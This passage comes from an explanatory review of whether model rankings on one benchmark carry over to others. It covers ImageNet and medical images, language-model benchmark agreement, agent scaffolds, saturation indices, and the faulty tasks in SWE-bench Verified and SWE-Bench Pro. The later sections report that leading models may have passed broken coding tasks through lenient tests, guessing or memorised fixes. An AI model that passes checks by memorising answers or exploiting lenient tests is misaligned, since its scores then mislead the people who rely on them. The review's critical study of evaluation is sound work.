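Apart from ties, the networks rank in the same order in the two full-data columns as on ImageNet, but a gap of 26 points on ImageNet shrank to about one point on retinal images. Raghu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet performance doesn't predict medical performance, which is true of the size of the differences but not of the order. A hospital might still sensibly prefer CBR-Tiny, which has a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters, but it would be giving up a little accuracy for a smaller and cheaper network.

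With 5,000 images and no pretraining, ResNet-50 performed worse than both smaller networks tested. Pretraining restored its lead. On chest X-rays, the ranking varied by condition even with the full dataset. ResNet-50 trained from scratch beat CBR-LargeT by less than half a point on three conditions and lost by two points or more on the other two.

*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) tested 16 ImageNet networks on 224,316 chest X-rays. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and chest X-ray performance was 0.08 for networks trained from scratch and 0.06 for pretrained ones. The pretrained networks were nearly tied, with AUCs from 0.853 to 0.866 and margins of error of about ±0.013, so much of their order could be due to chance. With only 16 networks, the correlation of 0.06 also has a wide 95% interval, from roughly −0.45 to 0.54.

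The AUCs of networks trained from scratch ranged from 0.814 to 0.866, a gap far larger than its margin of error, so near-ties don't explain the result for these networks. Older designs such as ResNet and DenseNet generally beat EfficientNet and MobileNet, which developers had created partly by automatic search for high ImageNet accuracy. Ke and colleagues suggest that this search fitted the designs too closely to ImageNet. Their own training procedure may also have contributed, because they used the same learning rate for every network and trained for only three passes through the data.

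### Which differences explain the conflict?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Source of the pictures | Training pictures | Training | Agreement with the ImageNet order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | Web | 2,040 to 75,750 | Fine-tuning | Strong |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Web | 2,040 to 75,750 | From scratch | Strong on larger datasets, weak on small ones |
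| Salaudeen and Hardt | Web | About 1 million | From scratch | Complete |
| Fang and colleagues | Practical use | 2,930 to 46,372 | Fine-tuning | Weak above 70% accuracy |
| Raghu and colleagues, retinas | Practical use | About 200,000 | Both | Nearly complete, but tiny gaps |
| Ke and colleagues | Practical use | Most of 224,316 | Both | None found |

Fang and colleagues favour an explanation based on where the pictures came from. When a large network is trained on web photographs, its training data probably includes images similar to any other web photograph, but nothing like a retina or a slide of stained cells. By a standard measure of how much image collections differ, their six datasets were further from ImageNet than Kornblith's twelve.

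The source of the images can't be the whole explanation, though. The beetle pictures, which show specimens from the Natural History Museum in London, had a rho of 0.97 with ImageNet, while CIFAR-10, whose images come from the web, had a rho of −0.10 in the same experiment. Cassava leaves look more like ImageNet photographs than microscope images of proteins do, but the cassava slope was lower. The beetle result is encouraging for the ecologist with many species of moth, and suggests that having many similar categories can matter more than where the pictures came from.

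The amount of data matters mainly for networks trained from scratch. Large networks trained this way had too few examples in both Kornblith's small datasets and Raghu's 5,000 retinal photographs. Pretraining largely removes this disadvantage, and Tuggener and colleagues found that it raised the correlation with ImageNet most where it improved accuracy most. But rankings can still disagree with ImageNet's when there is more data, as with Ke and colleagues' more than 200,000 X-rays, or when networks are pretrained, as when Fang and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on datasets about as large as Kornblith's.

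The size of the accuracy gaps between networks explains more. AlexNet and EfficientNet V2 are 28 points apart on ImageNet, so a new dataset would have to be very unusual to reverse their order. Many later networks improved on earlier ones by only a point or two, and a small peculiarity of the new task can outweigh a gap that small. This fits both the perfectly preserved ranking on ImageNot and the flat lines that Fang and colleagues found above 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

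The range of ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully explain why Fang and colleagues' results differ from those of Kornblith and colleagues, whose networks spanned only nine points, all above 70%, and still gave a correlation of 0.96. Kornblith and colleagues averaged over twelve datasets, which accounts for part of the difference. However, Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 alone when they repeated that comparison with their own procedure, so their procedure doesn't explain the difference. The tasks must also differ in some way that none of the explanations so far fully identifies.

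The newest architecture in these comparisons is ConvNeXt, from 2022. There is also some evidence on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and their captions. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP models and found that, with the architecture held fixed, CLIP's broader training data improved results on camera-trap, protein and cassava-leaf images. *LOVM* (2023) tests ways of predicting how vision-language models will rank on a new dataset without using any of its images. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy missed the changes in their order between datasets, but text descriptions of the new task partly predicted those changes.

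Some networks are consistently better on practical images, even though ImageNet accuracy is only weakly linked to performance on them. Fang and colleagues also compared the networks' ranking on each of the six datasets with their average performance on the other five. For camera traps, eye disease, proteins and cassava leaves, the ranking agreed better with that average than with ImageNet.

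## Do language model rankings agree from one benchmark to another?

Language model developers train on different and often undisclosed text, so a benchmark score reflects both a model's ability and its preparation for that kind of test. Two benchmarks may therefore rank the same models differently just because developers prepared the models for different tests.

### Training on the test task

The crudest kind of preparation for a benchmark is contamination, in which the training data includes leaked test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies a milder kind, which it calls training on the test task. A developer knows what sort of questions a benchmark contains and trains for them without using the test items. For example, the developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or try several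 mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons between models hard to interpret.

They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so they fitted the equation

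accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the computation spent on training, r the accuracy from guessing, c the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both advantages shrank to half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

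To check the method, the researchers deliberately gave copies of the older models an advantage by fine-tuning them on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorised answers. ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice benchmarks, are usually scored by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options together. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options together, as MMLU does, the newer models took a large lead on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably received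 more training on multiple-choice questions.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation makes benchmarks disagree, equal preparation should bring their rankings closer together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this as follows:

1. They took 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks that come with at least 1,000 training examples.
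2. They tested every model as released on every benchmark.
3. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on that benchmark's training examples, for five passes at each of three learning rates. They kept the version that did best on separate validation data.
4. They tested the resulting 1,464 models on the benchmarks' test items and ranked them.
5. They calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning.

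| Benchmarks compared | Tau, as released | Model pairs in the same order | Tau, after fine-tuning | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 276 pairs | 0.52 | 76% | 0.76 | 88% |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 78% | 0.84 | 92% |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the other 23 | 0.23 | 62% | 0.74 | 87% |

Tau rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Before fine-tuning, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed barely more than an average pair, so choosing a benchmark on the right subject would not have helped much.

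Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To test that, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. The base models' ranking on this measure before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the order was mostly present beforehand. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the tau was only 0.51.

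The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and all came out before 2025. Many pairs are easy to order because the models vary 200-fold in size, so the average tau is weak evidence of whether benchmarks agree on how to rank two strong models of the same size. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and only two required models to write out an answer. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. This was reasonable, but it may have removed cases where the method works badly.

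The higher agreement concerns a model's potential after fine-tuning, so it is relevant to a company that plans to adapt an open model to its own documents. The lower figure of 76% applies to somebody who will use a model as released. Some commercial developers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training examples, and using examples taken from other sources can distort comparisons between models. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the source.

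Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first trains on a single labelled example. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most frequent one, so this step doesn't use the correct answers. The choice of labelled example changed the score by less than 1%. After this training, the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks that had disagreed, became much more alike.

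Wang and Heckel also compared a seven-billion-parameter base model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. After the new preparation, the gap nearly disappeared, although a version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. But their second stage gives the models a lot of practice in mathematics, so it may have taught the base model what the fine-tuned versions had already learned. Either way, people who use the models without this preparation still get better answers from the fine-tuned versions.

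### Commonsense benchmarks and the tasks they should predict

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) asked whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that need common sense. They ranked 23 models, used as released, on four well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and on eight downstream tasks. These tasks include identifying a character's false belief, recognising sarcasm, and judging whether the events in a story are physically possible.

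The benchmark scores predicted performance on only some of these tasks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a statistical model to five of the six language model families and used it to predict scores in the sixth. The statistical model explained 48% of the variation in accuracy on false beliefs and 45% on physical events when it included the commonsense scores. For sarcasm and for CEI, a test of social and emotional inference, its predictions were worse than guessing the average score. On a task about what speakers imply without saying, language models with higher commonsense scores often did worse by one of the two metrics.

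Across all comparisons, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a downstream task by an average of six places. Two random orders of 23 models would differ by an average of (23² − 1) / (3 × 23) ≈ 7.7 places, which means much of the benchmark order did not carry over to the tasks. Typically, at most about one model ranked in the top three on both a benchmark and a task.

Part of this disorder is noise, because the downstream test sets are small. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 9 points on CEI, which has 31 items, and 3.5 points on the largest set, which has 201. This noise lowers correlations: if it makes up half the variation in the models' scores, even a perfect measure of their true ability would have a correlation of only √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with those scores. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the task on physical events had only about 100 items and was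 among the best predicted.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether repaired benchmarks are more useful, using versions of all four with faulty items removed or sentences reworded. Three of these ranked the models much as the originals did and predicted the downstream tasks no better. The fourth, a rewording of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had made earlier with two colleagues, ranked the models differently and predicted less well. Its Spearman correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

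These results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, who also found much weaker agreement between rankings of models as released. Equal fine-tuning might improve the prediction, but the downstream tasks have too few examples to try it.

A benchmark's label also did not reliably show which tasks its rankings would agree with. Gevers and Daelemans found that, over all pairs, benchmark rankings agreed less with rankings on tasks in the same category than with rankings on other tasks, although they had expected a social reasoning benchmark to predict social tasks best. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) report even sharper conflicts in *BenchBrowser*. Their search tool finds items on a given topic in more than 20 collections of benchmarks, and they compared the ranking of eight models on these items with their ranking on a dedicated test. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice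 test about Hinduism came almost last on items about Hinduism from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. When they looked through the items, they found three common reasons for reversals: different scoring, different definitions of the skill, and a switch from recalling facts to applying them. For example, "solving puzzles" meant locating coloured objects in one benchmark and helping a beginner with a crossword in another.

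### Rankings that carry over between libraries

The results for embedding models are much more encouraging. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that a computer can sort or search documents by meaning. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) ranked 24 of these models on three collections. The SHELF collection has 62,899 documents that language models wrote to order, with subjects from the Library of Congress. The other two are passages from Project Gutenberg books and LCSHBench, a set of real catalogue records. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed when the task was to assign each text one of 21 subjects.

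| Collections | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.87 | 0.76 | 88% |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.77 | 0.65 | 82% |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.96 | 0.84 | 92% |

Scores transferred poorly from SHELF to the catalogue records and book passages. A simple word-counting classifier trained on SHELF had a macro-F1 score (performance averaged over the subjects, with a maximum of 1) of 0.88 on SHELF, 0.41 on the catalogue records and 0.32 on the book passages. A library could use SHELF to shortlist embedding models but not to estimate how many of its books they would misclassify.

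The rankings may have agreed partly because Bommarito trained the same kind of simple classifier on top of each embedding model, using the same labelled documents. But they also agreed closely (rho 0.81 to 0.95) on searching, grouping and pairing documents by subject, which involved no such training.

How well rankings agree also depends on which models are compared. Among the first nine models tested, all fairly small, the correlation between rankings by subject and by genre on SHELF was 0.45. It rose to 0.82 when all 24 models were included. When Bommarito left out three of the weakest models, the agreement between SHELF and LCSHBench on subjects fell to 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.93. None of the models had more than 596 million parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Bommarito also cites FinMTEB, a benchmark of financial texts, on which a model's general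 rank did not reliably predict its performance.

### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by visiting websites or running code. It needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an agent leaderboard may rank scaffolds as much as models.

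Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the two in about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences and would reappear under new test conditions. For a ranking of models,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

where M is the variance of lasting differences between models, T the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, S the same for scaffolds, E the remaining noise, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds.

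Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If M and S are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks are added. Using four scaffolds instead of two would raise that limit to 0.8. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have increased reliability by at most about 0.10.

Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models alone. A company that buys a complete system can therefore trust its rank on similar tasks, although this doesn't show, for instance, that software maintainers would accept its code. A company that puts the model into its own software can trust the model's rank much less. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would be under two different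 scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.15, for a web browsing benchmark, to 0.85. They are rough because no benchmark had more than three scaffolds, and the lowest has a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

Combining different benchmarks improves reliability more than enlarging one. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine combined. They also compared their adjusted estimates of the models with rankings on four benchmarks they had not used. The average tau was 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of the scores, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models. Even after the adjustment, many models ranked next to each other were about equally likely to be in either order.

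### Is there one general ability?

Benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same skill. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares 29 models on versions of MMLU translated into several languages and on tests written in those languages. Rank correlations (tau) were 0.87 to 0.89 for three of the native-language tests, with the same five models at the top each time. Agreement was weakest for SwedishFacts. The paper cautions that strong models tend to do well on most tests, so high agreement may reflect general strength.

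Psychologists met the same pattern in human test scores and described it with a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation across tests. A standard way to look for one is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. In Zhang and colleagues' data, this first component explained 70% of the variance for models as released and 86% after equal fine-tuning. Estimates from other collections of benchmarks are similar:

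- almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026)
- 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which uses a related method
- 79% for recent leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026)
- 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though with only 19 models and five benchmarks

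These percentages sound like strong evidence for a single ability, but they mostly restate that the benchmarks correlate. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The figures in *One Capability or Many?* imply 12 benchmarks, so a share of 79% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.78. The research group Epoch AI found comparable values directly in *benchmark correlations*, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

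Differences in model size or release date could produce these correlations without a shared ability. Among children aged six to sixteen, vocabulary correlates with running speed because older children are better at both, and the link largely vanishes among children of the same age. Model size could have the same effect among language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's statistical model, in which size influences several separate abilities, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on principal components. Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks even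 when they rank current models differently.

Smaller, more specific differences remain once the general factor is removed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component, barely distinguishable from noise, that reflects being good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and found a general factor closely tied to model size, plus a part specific to each benchmark. Models trained to follow instructions did better on the part specific to an instruction-following test but worse on the part specific to MuSR, a reasoning test.

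For a choice between two models, the size of the gap between them matters most. Suppose scores on two benchmarks follow a normal distribution with correlation r, and one model leads another by d standard deviations on the first benchmark. The chance that it also leads on the second is

Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.78, this gives:

| Lead on the first benchmark | Chance of leading on the second |
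|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 96% |
| 1 standard deviation | 81% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 67% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 54% |

If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, a one-point lead on one benchmark predicts which model will lead on the other only slightly better than chance. A correlation of 0.78 is still high enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one nearly every time.

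In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on a real leaderboard by the general factor instead of the published average. The two orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% of the published list stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of them stayed in the top tenth. Many entries on that leaderboard were variants of the same few models, so small differences in scoring could easily reorder them. The new order isn't necessarily right for a particular user, because it deliberately leaves out specific strengths that might matter for their task.

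## What happens to a ranking when a benchmark saturates?

As a benchmark ages, the best models end up with nearly the same score, so very small leads become common. These leads hardly predict how the models will rank on another benchmark, and the model in first place may be no better than the next few.

### Saturation, stagnation and solved tasks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations in which the top scores bunch together. A benchmark has stagnated if nobody can reliably tell its best models apart. It has saturated if those models are also close to the highest score the benchmark allows, which may be below 100% because some reference answers are wrong. A saturated benchmark leaves no room for a better kind of model to pull ahead, as it still could on one that has only stagnated.

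Models can outperform people on a benchmark without saturating it. If people score 90% on a test with 10,000 items and four models score 91, 94, 96 and 98%, the test still ranks the models clearly.

A test can also saturate while the task it is meant to measure remains unsolved. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models work out what a user wants from a request. On SNIPS, a dataset with only seven kinds of smart-home request, 32 models got more than 80% right. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% but did very poorly on other datasets. On the hardest dataset, the best model reached only 53.7%.

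When the best score on a benchmark stops rising, the benchmark may have reached its ceiling, methods may have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest, and scores alone often don't show which. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They sorted 1,079 curves of the best score over time into three shapes. In 460 curves the record rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. The late jumps are a good reason not to dismiss a benchmark just because nobody has beaten its record lately.

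### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks for language models. They drew most of them from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and took the five best scores on each. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and m the effective number of test items, then

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

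R is the gap between the first- and fifth-place scores divided by SE, the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 if the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues divide it into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

A study of 60 benchmarks found high or very high saturation on 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation. On MATH-500, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems, and the saturation index was 0.92.

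The unusual part of the formula is m. In the ordinary formula for sampling error, it would be the number of test items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and they wanted to stop test size from dominating the results. This choice has a large effect. Take a benchmark with 1,000 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%:

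| Effective number of items | SE, in points | R | Index | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n ≈ 32 | 7.2 | 0.28 | 0.93 | Very high |
| n = 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.56 | 0.09 | Low |

Using √n makes the formula treat 1,000 items as if they were 32. Under the paper's 95% criterion, models scoring 92% and 75% on those items would then count as statistically alike, which is hard to accept.

### How far the count of 29 depends on one setting

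Akhtar and colleagues found that changing the index's settings hardly affects the order of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated, but does affect how the benchmarks are binned.

| Change from the default | Spearman's rho with the default order | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48% |
| m = 1, which ignores test size | 0.88 | 23% |
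| m = n instead of √n | 0.92 | 18% |

In the formula, replacing √n with n multiplies R² by √n, which raises the index to the power √n. Any index below 0.9 then falls below 0.7 if the benchmark has at least 12 items, so only the 14 benchmarks in the top bin could remain highly saturated. MATH-500 is in that bin but would not remain highly saturated, so the headline count would drop from 29 to at most 13. With m = 1, almost every benchmark would instead land in the top bin. The 23% that stayed in place are 14 of 60, the same number that was already in that bin.

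Akhtar and colleagues write that most changes are between neighbouring bins. But of the five benchmarks they describe in detail, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench would fall by three bins if m = n, and TruthfulQA by two.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
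| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.0001 |

Even when it uses n, the index can indicate low saturation for equally good models. With five such models and independent errors, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 1.64 standard errors between first and fifth place. That gap gives an index of 0.07, which counts as low saturation. In the example with 92% and 90%, the gap is 1.56 standard errors, so luck could easily explain it. A gap of that size would be stronger evidence of a real difference if the models shared errors, but the index doesn't take shared errors into account.

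The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation, because it has no independent measure of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, so the leader is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are therefore better described as having top scores that are close together than as having no room left for improvement. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the index to creative-writing benchmarks with the same default settings, so its results call for the same caution.

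### Which benchmarks last longest?

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation, and report that age and test size are the strongest predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of test items. If the scores stay at 92% and 90% while the test grows from 1,000 to 100,000 items, the index falls from 0.93 to 0.46.

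The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is fairly weak. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That is a difference of only a few benchmarks, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age did show a consistent effect in a regression that included the other features, but 60 benchmarks is a small sample for separating the effects of so many features.

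They found no sign that keeping test items private helps prevent saturation, and they advise benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, since secrecy can't stop models from getting better at a task. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. Even if secrecy halved the rate of high saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time.

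Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and in their abstract Akhtar and colleagues credit expert authorship with making benchmarks more resistant to saturation. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and they concede that age may explain part of the difference. Experts may also write harder questions, which would delay saturation whoever wrote them. Expert-written benchmarks can still saturate, as MATH-500 has.

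### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified looked saturated in early 2026, and its developer abandoned it. Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company built SWE-bench Verified from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, in which many tasks were unfair. Three developers checked each of 1,699 tasks, OpenAI discarded 68% of them, and 500 of the rest became the new benchmark. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 16% on the old benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the code was public.

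By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out.

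That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". A model that solved every other task and none of the 82 would score about 84%, so the leading models seemed to have almost no room left to improve.

Faulty tasks can also distort the ranking of the leading models. Suppose model X solves 405 of the 418 sound tasks and 10 of the faulty ones, while model Y solves 393 and 30. Y ranks first with 84.6% against 83.0%, although X is better on the sound tasks. Y may have guessed more of the hidden requirements or memorized them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some official fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

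In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed the apparent ceiling with a score of 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had thought the benchmark saturated well below 100% and hadn't been sure such a score was possible. By Akhtar and colleagues' definitions, progress had stagnated at around 81%, but the benchmark had not saturated.

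To reach 93.9%, the model must have passed at least 51 of the roughly 82 faulty tasks. It may have worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or seen the answers. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's own report, the model's gains remained after Anthropic removed tasks the model seemed to have memorised, however strict the filter. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump, though a filter can only remove the memorisation it detects.

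### The successor had the same trouble

SWE-Bench Pro at first seemed to solve the problem. Scale Labs, part of the company that created the benchmark, reported that the best models solved only about 23% of its tasks at launch, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 tasks in one language for the older benchmark.

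*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the feature the model was supposed to add. In one task, the tests accepted only solutions that repeated a mistake made by the original programmers.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then did its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision found that 27% of the tasks were broken, and software engineers found 34% in a separate review. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

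If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, then at least a tenth of all tasks are broken ones that the model passed. Some of these passes probably come from lenient tests that accept incomplete solutions, and others may come from guessing or memory. The published score counts them the same as correct solutions to sound tasks.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't use them to re-rank the models on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit record and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a separate score for that part. This would be more useful than reporting scores to another decimal place. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing,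 rather than tasks taken from the history of public projects.

### Choosing among nearly tied models

The order of the leaders on a saturated benchmark is mostly noise, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer. In an extreme example from October 2026, SvelteBench, a small test of web programming, listed 31 models with perfect scores and numbered them 1 to 31 in alphabetical order of provider. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked 71st with 93.3%. Scores differ in steps of about 1.1 points, which suggests 90 attempts per model, so six failed attempts would separate 71st place from first. The benchmark can still distinguish these models from much weaker ones.

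A harder benchmark can restore the differences between models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions of a coding benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 comes first. In the new version, the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
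| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between first and last place grew from 7.6 points on the old version to 21.6 on the new one. Five of the six models kept their relative order, but SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. The best score on the old version was only 55%, so a benchmark can hide large differences between models even when its tasks are far from solved. The new version has both harder tasks and stricter grading, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

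Whether the wider gaps matter depends on the work. Someone who needs large changes to complicated programs has good reason to use the harder benchmark. For easier work, a saturated benchmark can still be useful. If its items are sound, haven't leaked and resemble the user's own tasks, high scores throughout the top group mean all those models can do the job, and the user can choose by price or speed.

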